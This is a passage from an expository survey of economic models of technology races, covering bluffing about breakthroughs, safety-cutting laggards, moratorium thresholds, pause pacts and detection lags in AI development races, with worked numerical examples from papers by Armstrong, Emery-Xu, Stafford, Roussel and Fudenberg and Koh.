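The saving from a licence is 0.75 at either prize because it comes from lower costs. The leader's loss from informing the rival grows with the prize, from 0.38 to 1.80, because it comes from a lower chance of winning. The saving and the loss are equal at a prize of 41. Above that, the leader conceals its discovery, and the product takes about four and a half months longer on average. A larger prize can therefore slow innovation, although direct development is unprofitable if the prize is below 6. Kim and Poggi report that Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) also found that high final rewards lead firms to withhold intermediate discoveries, in a model where competitors can copy whatever a firm discloses.

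The result depends on the legal right to keep using one's own discovery, called a prior-use defence. Without it, a firm that conceals a discovery risks being barred from using it when its rival finds and patents the same thing. In this example, if the defence succeeds no more than 80% of the time, the firms can sustain patenting and licensing however large the prize. The result also depends on secrecy, because if rivals could see each other's discoveries, the first firm to make one would always patent it.

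In this model, revealing a lead hurts the leader when the prize is high, because the informed rival competes more effectively. In the two-breakthrough race with a prize of 2.8, the informed rival drops out instead.

### Bluffing

A firm with no breakthrough would also like its rival to think it has one. If rivals believed such claims, a bluffer could get its rival to quit and expect a profit of 0.80, compared with 0.40 from racing honestly. Every firm would then claim a breakthrough at the start, and rivals would learn to ignore the claim.

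A bluff can work if enough claims of a lead are true. At a prize of 2.8, a firm quits once it is 78% sure that it is behind, so an unverified claim can make it quit even if up to 22% of such claims are false. The bluff only has to last until the rival has left for good. If the rival can easily return, the bluffer gains much less, because the rival will come back when the promised product fails to appear.

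Most claims stay honest because a firm loses more by making a false claim than a true one. A flat fee on every claim wouldn't work, because a fee of 0.45 is enough to stop a true leader from claiming its lead, while stopping a bluffer takes 0.80. The bluffer is harder to deter because a firm that races honestly has an even chance of getting ahead and paying the fee later anyway.

A promised completion date works better. Suppose a firm that claims the breakthrough must also promise to finish within a year, and the rival quits in response. A true leader misses the date 37% of the time and a bluffer 74%. A lateness penalty between about 0.73 and 1.22 then deters bluffers but not leaders from making the claim. Gill describes a similar model by Bayus and colleagues (2001), in which antitrust penalties for missing an announced launch date let a firm with low development costs deter a rival by announcing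 an early date.

The software industry used the word "vaporware" for products that companies announced long before they could deliver them. Bayus and colleagues found that, of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% took at least six months to reach the market and 22% took at least a year. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. The delays alone are weak evidence of bluffing, since even an honest leader in the example above would miss its date more than a third of the time.

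## Whether a laggard withdraws or cuts safety

A laggard in the races described so far could try to catch up by spending more, copying the leader or taking a long shot. If the technology is dangerous, a laggard can also save time by skipping precautions. This creates a disaster risk, which is the chance that development destroys every developer's payoff.

In most models of this choice, each developer decides once how careful to be, taking part costs nothing, and nobody can leave. A laggard that cedes such a race spends on safety instead of speed, but it remains in the race and may still win.

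### The danger of a small lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The number e is called enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

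Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the laggard's is 0.7, and both know this. If both took full precautions, the leader would win. But the laggard could then overtake by cutting its safety level to just below 0.7, the leader would respond by cutting its own, and so on. The cuts end when the leader's safety level reaches 0.3 and the laggard has no precautions left to drop. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

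At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard withdraws sooner. To beat a leader with safety level s, it has to cut its own safety to s − 0.3, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Losing is worth 0.5s to it. The two payoffs are equal when s is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so there is no danger of disaster when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

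This is nearly the opposite of epsilon-preemption, where even the smallest visible lead ends the competition. The laggard in those models quits because staying in costs money. Here staying is free, so the laggard remains a threat, and the smaller the lead, the fewer precautions the leader can take and still win.

### Why knowing less can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows any team's capability. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and an upper limit. The higher the limit, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

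| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close. As the upper limit rises, it becomes unlikely that two teams are close, but even less likely that both are weak. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in most of the table. It is safer in the fourth row, where enmity is moderate and many teams are weak.

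### How a laggard responds to a known lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. Their competitors are states, and the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where k is the difference between the two scores. The number m is the race's decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a refinement of an existing one.

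In this model, revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut safety if they turn out to be close, because each then knows that a small cut could decide the race.

The second effect weakens quickly as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are equal and publicly known, each state's safety level is 2/(me), so halving decisiveness doubles it. When capabilities are private, a state doesn't know whether its rival is close enough for a small cut in safety to matter, so it changes its behaviour less as decisiveness falls. Public information is therefore safer at low and moderate decisiveness, and private information is safer at high decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, the switch occurs at a decisiveness of 6. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it depends on enmity being high.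 The race is never more dangerous if states don't know even their own capabilities, but few states are in that position.

It is natural to suppose that when states are far apart, the laggard sees that it can't win and becomes more careful. Whether it does depends on enmity. The payoffs in the model imply that the laggard's safety level is

(1 − e) × (leader's safety level) + 1/(mP),

unless this exceeds 1. As the lead grows, the leader becomes more careful, so the laggard has more to gain from letting it win, and the first term rises. The second term falls, because a state's own precautions matter only if it wins, and the laggard is now less likely to. If the laggard gains nothing from its rival's victory, the first term is zero and only the falling one is left.

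The table shows the equilibrium for a decisiveness of 10.

| Lead in capability | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.1% |

At an enmity of 0.5, both states become more careful as the lead grows. At an enmity of 1, the laggard becomes more reckless, and the race gets safer only because the leader can take more precautions and is more likely to win.

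In the races described so far, a losing state's carelessness does no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests before the race ends, so overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. Giving the loser more weight makes both states less careful, because some of the benefit of a state's precautions now comes when its rival wins. If the two count equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety levels fall by a quarter at an enmity of 0.5 and by half at an enmity of 1. Whether the laggard stops also matters more in such a race, because a laggard that keeps testing with little hope of winning still adds to the danger.

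### What the historical cases show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War examples. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev was bluffing, and a bluff like his should make a laggard quit, but the United States sped up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its lead.

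That seems doubtful, since the United States had a great deal to lose from falling behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the launch of Sputnik the same month as an example of a proven lead, but the United States sped up after that too, launching a satellite four months later. They attribute the difference to the size of the gap, which was small for satellites. In both cases, the evidence is about how fast the laggard worked, which is only a rough guide to how many precautions it skipped.

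Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the atomic bomb fits decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see that more money would bring a bomb closer. Spending on development rose sharply, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that spending on safety fell relative to it.

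### When a laggard would rather wait

A laggard with time to learn may not have to choose immediately between withdrawing and cutting safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race with many rounds, in which a state can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands it better. A state that has learned more can also choose a weaker version that it knows how to use safely.

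Suppose that learning is very slow and the leader uses a well-understood version. Each attempt by either side has a 20% chance of ending the race. If the leader's attempt ends it, the chance of disaster is 5%. The laggard has no well-understood version, so if its attempt ends the race, disaster is as likely as victory. Suppose the laggard loses 1 in a disaster and e, its enmity, if its rival wins. Its expected loss is then 0.5 when its own attempt ends the race and 0.05 + 0.95e when the leader's does. The laggard therefore holds back if enmity is below about 0.47 and gambles if it is higher.

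A gamble by the laggard can make the leader reckless too. Suppose the leader also has a more powerful version that ends the race 40% of the time, with a disaster in a quarter of those cases. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's best choice is to use it, hoping to finish before the laggard causes a disaster or wins. The overall chance of disaster rises from 5% to 31%. If the laggard caught up, it would also have a well-understood version, both developers would use their well-understood versions, and the chance of disaster would fall back to 5%.

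Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race is safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. With moderate enmity or a weak laggard, the uneven race is safer. In the one-round models, close races are the most dangerous. They can be safer here because level rivals can expect to win later with a safer version. At an enmity of 1, the laggard in the example would gamble no matter how poor its odds, since losing would be as bad for it as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues rule out enmity that high, and they leave to future work any race that ends because the laggard gives up.

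### Paying a laggard to withdraw

A leader might offer the laggard something in return for leaving. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In their model, research costs money in every period and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. Each discovery brings some benefit, and one will eventually be transformative AI, which ends the race.

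A laggard can drop out in this model, unlike in the one-round models. It quits permanently once the gap reaches a threshold, unless ordinary discoveries bring enough benefit to justify the research even with almost no chance of winning. In that case, it keeps researching however far behind it is.

Under the pact, the laggard stops researching. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

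In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather race when the gap is one, because it has a good chance of overtaking, and the leader would rather race than share when the gap is three or more. If losing is worth −1 instead, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never keep to it. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement possible, because the leader then has more reason to fear a laggard that is still some way behind.

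Cash doesn't always work as a substitute for sharing discoveries. Suppose the laggard would quit without being paid once it was five discoveries behind. If the leader pays it to stop, the gap grows, and once the gap reaches five the leader can stop paying. A laggard that sees this coming would restart its research when the gap was four. The leader would then refuse to pay at four, which gives the laggard a reason to restart at three, and so on back to the beginning. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last a long time.

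Some pacts hold even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is researching in secret, particularly if accidents are likely or harmful, or transformative AI is a long way off. An accident would reveal the laggard's secret research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But the leader may sometimes have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating, so such a pact may collapse even if both sides are honest.

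Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final version, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is unclear how much of this restraint the bargain explains. Many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

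The pact can work even with a laggard that gains nothing from its rival's victory. In the example with the gap of two, the laggard expects to lose 4 per period once the leader wins, but it accepts because it gets discoveries it can use before then. This works only if the end of the race is distant, so a laggard that expected transformative AI within a year or two would have little reason to accept.

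### Thresholds for a moratorium

The one-round models above treat a disaster as no worse than a rival's complete victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, it can be much worse. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs C, so W corresponds to enmity. A winner that raced causes a disaster 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused never does.

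If the leader pauses, the laggard pauses too when

C ≥ W × P × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1.

Here P is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures technological uncertainty. The leader's threshold has 1 − P in place of P, so as the lead grows, the leader's threshold falls and the laggard's rises. The table gives the smallest cost of disaster at which each would pause when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

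| Lead | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If neither state is ahead and the loss from a disaster is 5, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same, and races otherwise. If the lead is 0.2 and the loss from a disaster is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, and the chance of disaster is about 6%.

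Here a laggard that gains nothing from its rival's victory may still pause, because a disaster would leave it worse off than losing. At a lead of 0.2, it pauses if it thinks a disaster would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a victory would be good. If a rival's safe victory were worth 0.3 to it, the threshold would fall to 2.2 times. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments take the danger more seriously than before. This evidence does not show how a government would weigh a disaster against winning.

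The finding that distant laggards are the hardest to persuade assumes that racing costs nothing. A state's recklessness does harm only if it wins, so a laggard with almost no chance of winning risks almost nothing by racing, but it also gains very little. When a disaster means a loss of 2, racing improves the laggard's expected payoff by 0.09 at a lead of 0.2, and by less than 0.01 at a lead of 0.5. If racing cost 0.02 more than pausing, the laggard would pause at the larger lead and race at the smaller one. Adding even a small research cost therefore restores the result of the older dropout models, in which a large enough lead makes the laggard withdraw.

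### Pausing from behind

An informal online essay, *pause from behind losing heroically*, argues that a laggard may do best to stop first and prove to the leader that it has stopped. If the laggard can't win, it should want the leader to win safely. Once the leader no longer has to hurry, it should also want to win safely, so it pauses too, until the laggard restarts or the leader has reduced the danger as far as it can.

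Withdrawing is worthwhile only if the laggard has very little chance of winning and prefers the leader's victory to a disaster. Suppose the laggard values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and the chance of disaster is 20% if it continues and 10% if it stops. Stopping is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Continuing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5p), where p is its chance of finishing first, so it should stop if p is below 12.5%. If it valued a rival's victory at 0.1, it should stop only if p were below 1.4%. If it valued a rival's victory at 0, the same as a disaster, any chance of winning would be enough to keep it going.

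Coming second must also be worth little, because a company that could sell a good second-best system has a reason to carry on even if it is certain to lose. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost of research. A laggard with high costs might stop because it was losing money, even if it cared nothing about the leader's safety.

The condition least likely to hold is that the leader slows down. To do so, it has to know that the laggard has stopped and be confident of noticing a restart in time to respond. Kocourek's point about breakthroughs applies here too, since it is hard to prove that secret work isn't happening. If the leader in the example had only an even chance of slowing down, the laggard should stop only if its chance of winning were below about 6%, instead of 12.5%.

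The leader may also have other reasons to continue. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. This suggests that a rival's defeat may not slow a leader down, but it is weak evidence about what a leader would do in peacetime, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

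With more than two developers, the effect of a withdrawal on safety also depends on which one withdraws. Suppose three teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have publicly known capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is 0.2, because its nearest rival is 0.2 behind. That level rises to 0.5 if the second-place team withdraws, but stays at 0.2 if the third-place team does.

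## When a developer stops and its rival does not know

A lagging developer that stops to make a race safer will succeed only if the leader notices. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, a working paper about two firms that start with equally advanced technology. Each firm improves its technology at the same steady pace until it stops for good, and it continues to earn from that technology afterward.

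Development has no direct cost, but it can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies, and lasts until both firms have stopped. A developer can only choose when to stop, whereas in the one-shot safety models it chose how many precautions to take.

### How far the firms go when each sees the other stop

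When a firm's rival has already stopped, more development would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage but also put them all at risk. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain exceeds the hazard. For example, it should continue if another year of work would raise profits by 30% and the hazard is 20% a year. The interest rate doesn't affect this choice, because it shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

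This rule gives two reference points. The frozen-rival point is where a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same technology level. The monopolist's point is where a firm would stop if its rival had never improved on its original technology. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier always stops between these two points if each firm immediately sees when the other stops.

Development can't continue past the frozen-rival point. Suppose that point comes after 3.5 years and both firms are still developing then. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the danger by stopping while the two are still level. Continuing can't be better, because further progress wouldn't be worth the risk even if the rival stood still, and a rival that kept going would also take some of the firm's profit. The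 same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each knows that if it stops, the others will see this and follow.

The lower limit assumes that a firm's progress raises its profit by at least as large a percentage when its rival's technology is better as when it is worse. This is plausible if a firm with a close rival can win customers by improving, while a firm far ahead already has most of them. Under this assumption, the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist, so it doesn't stop before the point where the monopolist would. The only other way the race could end before that point is for both firms to stop at the same moment, but then either could wait an instant, see the other stop, and profit by carrying on alone.

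In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market according to the gap between their technologies. The market is worth more to a firm with better technology, and its value grows at a rate of 30% a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. Their equations give the following results, with all times in years.

| Market share of a firm one year ahead | Monopolist's point | Frozen-rival point | When the firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
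|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both at 1.0 | 22% |
| 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | Both at 3.5 | 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | One at 3.9, the other at 4.2 | 88% |

The frontier always halts in this example, but usually too late when a lead is valuable. In the second row, a monopolist would have stopped with a 44% chance of disaster. Seeing each other's decisions lets the firms coordinate on stopping but doesn't remove the competition that makes them want to go so far.

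In the second row, both firms stop together in every equilibrium, because a firm would earn less by stopping first at any earlier date. In the third row, one firm gains by stopping early. It falls slightly behind, so its rival has less to gain from improving further and stops at 4.2 years instead of 4.7. The lower risk makes up for the first firm's lost market share. The firms are level until one stops, so only their expectations determine which one stops first, and that firm earns less than its rival.

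Competition matters much less in another example, where better technology lowers production costs and each firm chooses how much to produce. With one set of values for costs, demand and the hazard, the monopolist's point is 0.51 and the frozen-rival point is 0.59, so competition can extend development by at most 15%.

### When news of a stop arrives late

The next version of the model adds the random detection lag. News of a stop doesn't include its date, and until it arrives, the firm has to judge from the lack of news whether its rival has stopped. Suppose there was an even chance that the rival stopped a year ago, and the lag averages a year. If the firm has heard nothing since, it should put the probability that its rival has stopped at 27%.

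Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which a year of development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is 1, so disaster takes a year on average, and the interest rate is 0.1. (The paper says that the interest rate should be higher than the growth of profits when both firms race, which is 0.25 here. The example breaks this condition, but the payoffs below are finite anyway because of the high hazard.)

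If each firm now earns 1 a year and both stop immediately, each has a safe income worth 1/0.1 = 10. If both race forever, their profits grow at 0.25 a year until a disaster occurs, and each firm is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.25) = 1.18. Both would therefore much rather stop together, and would do so at once if they could see each other stop.

A firm that stops alone takes a risk. If its rival never found out, its profit would shrink at 0.25 a year until disaster, and its position would be worth only 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74. If its rival will stop on hearing the news, stopping first is worth

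0.74 + 9.26 × ω / (ω + 1.35),

where ω is the detection rate, so that the lag averages 1/ω years. The 9.26 is the difference between a safe income and the 0.74, and the fraction allows for the danger and lost profit before the news arrives.

The table compares this with the position of a firm whose rival has already stopped and which keeps developing until it finds out.

| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
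|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

Stopping second is always better than stopping first, because the firm gains ground on its rival during the lag. If a firm were certain that its rival was stopping today, it would stop today too and collect the full 10. But if it only expects its rival to stop at some point, it has a reason to wait. The rival has the same reason, so the race becomes a war of attrition.

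At a lag of 15 years, stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever. If the lag is longer, a firm that expects its rival to continue until it hears of a stop should continue too, so the race can go on until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's notation, racing forever is self-enforcing when the detection rate is below

rα / (λ − α + β) = 0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15,

where r is the interest rate, λ the hazard, α the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. A higher hazard lowers this threshold, so firms can put up with slower news when the technology is more dangerous. So does stronger competition, because a firm that stops is exposed to its rival's progress only until the rival finds out, while a firm that races is exposed for as long as the race lasts.

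Fifteen years is a very long lag when disaster takes a year on average. The news would have only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before a disaster, yet that is enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because a safe income is worth more than eight times as much as the race. Even if the hazard were barely above 0.5, the lowest at which both firms want to stop together, the lag would have to exceed about five years for an endless race to be possible. In this example, slow news is therefore a poor explanation for an endless race between two firms that both want to stop. Even with a longer lag, the firms could still stop together on a date they both expected.

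A shorter lag can still do damage because it gives each firm a reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn quickly enough that a rival has stopped, the extra development is limited in every equilibrium. In the example, their formula applies when the lag averages less than about 20 days. With a lag of a week, the frontier advances for at most another five months on average, and with a lag of a day, at most another 15 days.

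### When the rival might never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would continue no matter what. In the last version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm is either rational, with the payoffs above, or "crazy", meaning it never stops. A company that didn't believe in the danger would also never stop, so a "crazy" firm needn't be irrational in the everyday sense.

Suppose the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. Both firms might still stop today without waiting for news, or one might stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection affects these two plans in opposite ways.

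If both firms plan to stop today, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is crazy, the firm gains 0.44 by waiting, because racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping alone is worth 0.74. The rival is crazy with 92% probability, so the expected gain is 0.40. If the rival is rational and has stopped, the firm loses part of its safe income by waiting. With a lag of four years it loses 5.88, which is an expected loss of 0.49 at 8% probability. This is more than the expected gain, so the firm does better to stop today. With a lag of one year it loses only 3.13, an expected loss of 0.26, so the firm waits and the plan to stop together fails.

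With a lag of one year, stopping first is worth 4.68 to the firm if its rival is rational and 0.74 if the rival isn't. The expected value is 1.07, which is less than the 1.18 from racing. With a lag of three months, the expected value of stopping first rises to 1.31, so the firm should stop.

At these odds, simultaneous stopping fails once the detection rate exceeds about 0.43 (a lag of 2.3 years). Stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79 (a lag of just under seven months). Between these two rates, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Shortening the detection lag from three years to one would therefore remove the firms' only way of stopping.

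Even very fast detection doesn't guarantee that rational firms stop. Two rational firms could still race forever up to 38% of the time if detection takes a month, and up to 30% if it is immediate. If the odds are below 0.049 (a probability of 4.7%), detection doesn't help at any speed.

A firm can be willing to stop first even when it is 92% sure that its rival won't follow, again because the high hazard makes the race worth so little that even a small chance of safety is attractive. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would have to put at least a 13% probability on its rival being rational before any detection speed could help. These figures are useful for comparing cases, but they aren't estimates of how much trust real companies need.

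### When a pause is reversible

In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and have the same payoffs, so there is no laggard. If one firm had started ahead and then stopped, a laggard could safely keep going until it drew level, because only the frontier creates danger, and it would profit from doing so. A leader that wanted to end the race by stopping for good would therefore have to give up its lead.

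*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race where this can happen. Each firm can now choose any speed, from a pause to full speed, and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. If the frontier is above it, existing technology remains dangerous, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

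The firms are pacing when they keep the frontier exactly at the safety threshold. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader advances only as fast as safety does. If it is already above the threshold, it may pause until safety or its rival reaches its level. This is almost the reverse of epsilon-preemption, in which the laggard quits and the leader continues.

The laggard races because its progress raises its profit without adding to the danger. Slowing down would also make the leader wait longer, and the leader might decide to race instead.

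Whether pacing is possible depends on the hazard above the threshold. Both technologies advance faster by 1 − g in a joint race than under pacing, so both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this difference in profit growth, a firm prefers a joint race to joint pacing. It can secure at least the joint-race payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing from a level start can't be an equilibrium.

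A leader that slows down alone gives up more, because it loses (1 − g)α of its own growth and its rival doesn't slow down in return. If the hazard is above a second, higher cutoff, the leader would still rather slow down for a while than race, even if its rival always races. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

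These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the safety threshold. They also apply when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value.

If the gains and losses from progress are still 0.5 and 0.25, safety advances at half of full speed, and the interest rate is 0.3, then the cutoffs are 0.125 and 0.25. In the table, leads are in years of full-speed development, and the leader starts on the safety threshold.

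| Hazard above the threshold | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Longest lead at which the leader waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Yes | No | None |
| 0.15 | Yes | Yes | 7 months |
| 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 2.1 years |
| 0.24 | Yes | Yes | 5.1 years |
| 0.30 | No | Yes | Any |

A leader with a long lead is less willing to wait because it would have to forgo growth for longer while its rival catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always made the leader safer, but here it can make the leader race.

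Even when the lead is short, the leader's best choice depends on what the laggard will do after catching up. Suppose the hazard is 0.20 and the leader is six months ahead, so that the laggard needs a year to catch up. If the leader earns 1 a year now, racing immediately is worth 4.00 to it. Waiting is worth 5.10 if the laggard will pace after catching up, but only 3.83 if the laggard will keep racing. The leader can't infer which it will do from its current speed, because both kinds of laggard start by racing.

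Faster safety research generally favours pacing. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed in this example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.025 and 0.05. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. The race then moves above the threshold so slowly that it adds little danger.

Firms can also remember what their rivals have done. In one such equilibrium, both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. This works if both prefer pacing together to racing each other and the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff. Above that cutoff, a firm might not carry out its threat to race.

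Fudenberg and Koh also show that when the hazard is below the first cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, even strategies with memory can't prevent a race between level firms. The discounting condition is demanding, since in the example with a hazard of 0.10, the interest rate would have to be above 115% a year.

### Progress hidden until deployment

An AI company may have a more advanced model than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, a fixed time before a new model becomes public. Until then, the model earns nothing, creates no danger, and is invisible to the rival.

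A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half of full speed and the deployment lag is two years, that lead equals one year of full-speed development. Once the rival sees the first unexpected model, it races too, but it can't close the gap.

Joint pacing survives only if the extra profit from this lead is smaller than the loss from the race that follows. Fudenberg and Koh give the longest lag at which it does, L*, as the solution to an equation that sets the value of secretly racing equal to the value of pacing. When the hazard is constant above the threshold, the value of secretly racing is

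(1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b.

Here L is the deployment lag, b = r − α + β + λ and a = b − β(1 − g). The first term covers the period when the cheat's public technology is pulling ahead of a rival that is still pacing, and the second covers the race afterwards. The value of pacing is 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 5.71 in the example.

This gives a longest lag of 1.2 years with a hazard of 0.15, 4.5 years with a hazard of 0.20, and 12.2 years with a hazard of 0.24. Below the first cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing. Once the hazard reaches the second cutoff, pacing survives at any lag, because a firm would keep to the safety threshold whatever its rival did. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

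Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. A company could, for instance, give an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, a permanent place inside it. In their model, this would help by shortening the time a company can cheat unnoticed. The assumption that undeployed models are harmless probably makes cheating look more tempting than it is. If undeployed models were dangerous too, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before earning anything from them.

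The case for faster detection is weaker if companies don't trust one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms are known to be rational and start out pacing, so faster detection only makes cheating less profitable. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms have to stop a race already under way, and faster detection can persuade each to wait for proof before stopping. An outside evaluator might therefore do more to preserve an agreement than to create one.

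### Adding the cost of research

Both papers assume two firms with the same profit function and the same view of the hazard. If one firm thought the danger was half as great as its rival did, it might want to race while the rival wanted to pace. Both papers also assume that the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If the firms cared about the harm to everyone else too, pacing would be easier to sustain.

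For a laggard, the most important assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that research is free, which gives it a reason to catch up however far behind it is. Suppose instead that research costs 0.8 a year at any speed, while a firm level with the leader would earn 1 a year. Suppose also that the hazard is high enough that the leader always keeps to the safety threshold. The other numbers are the same as in the example.

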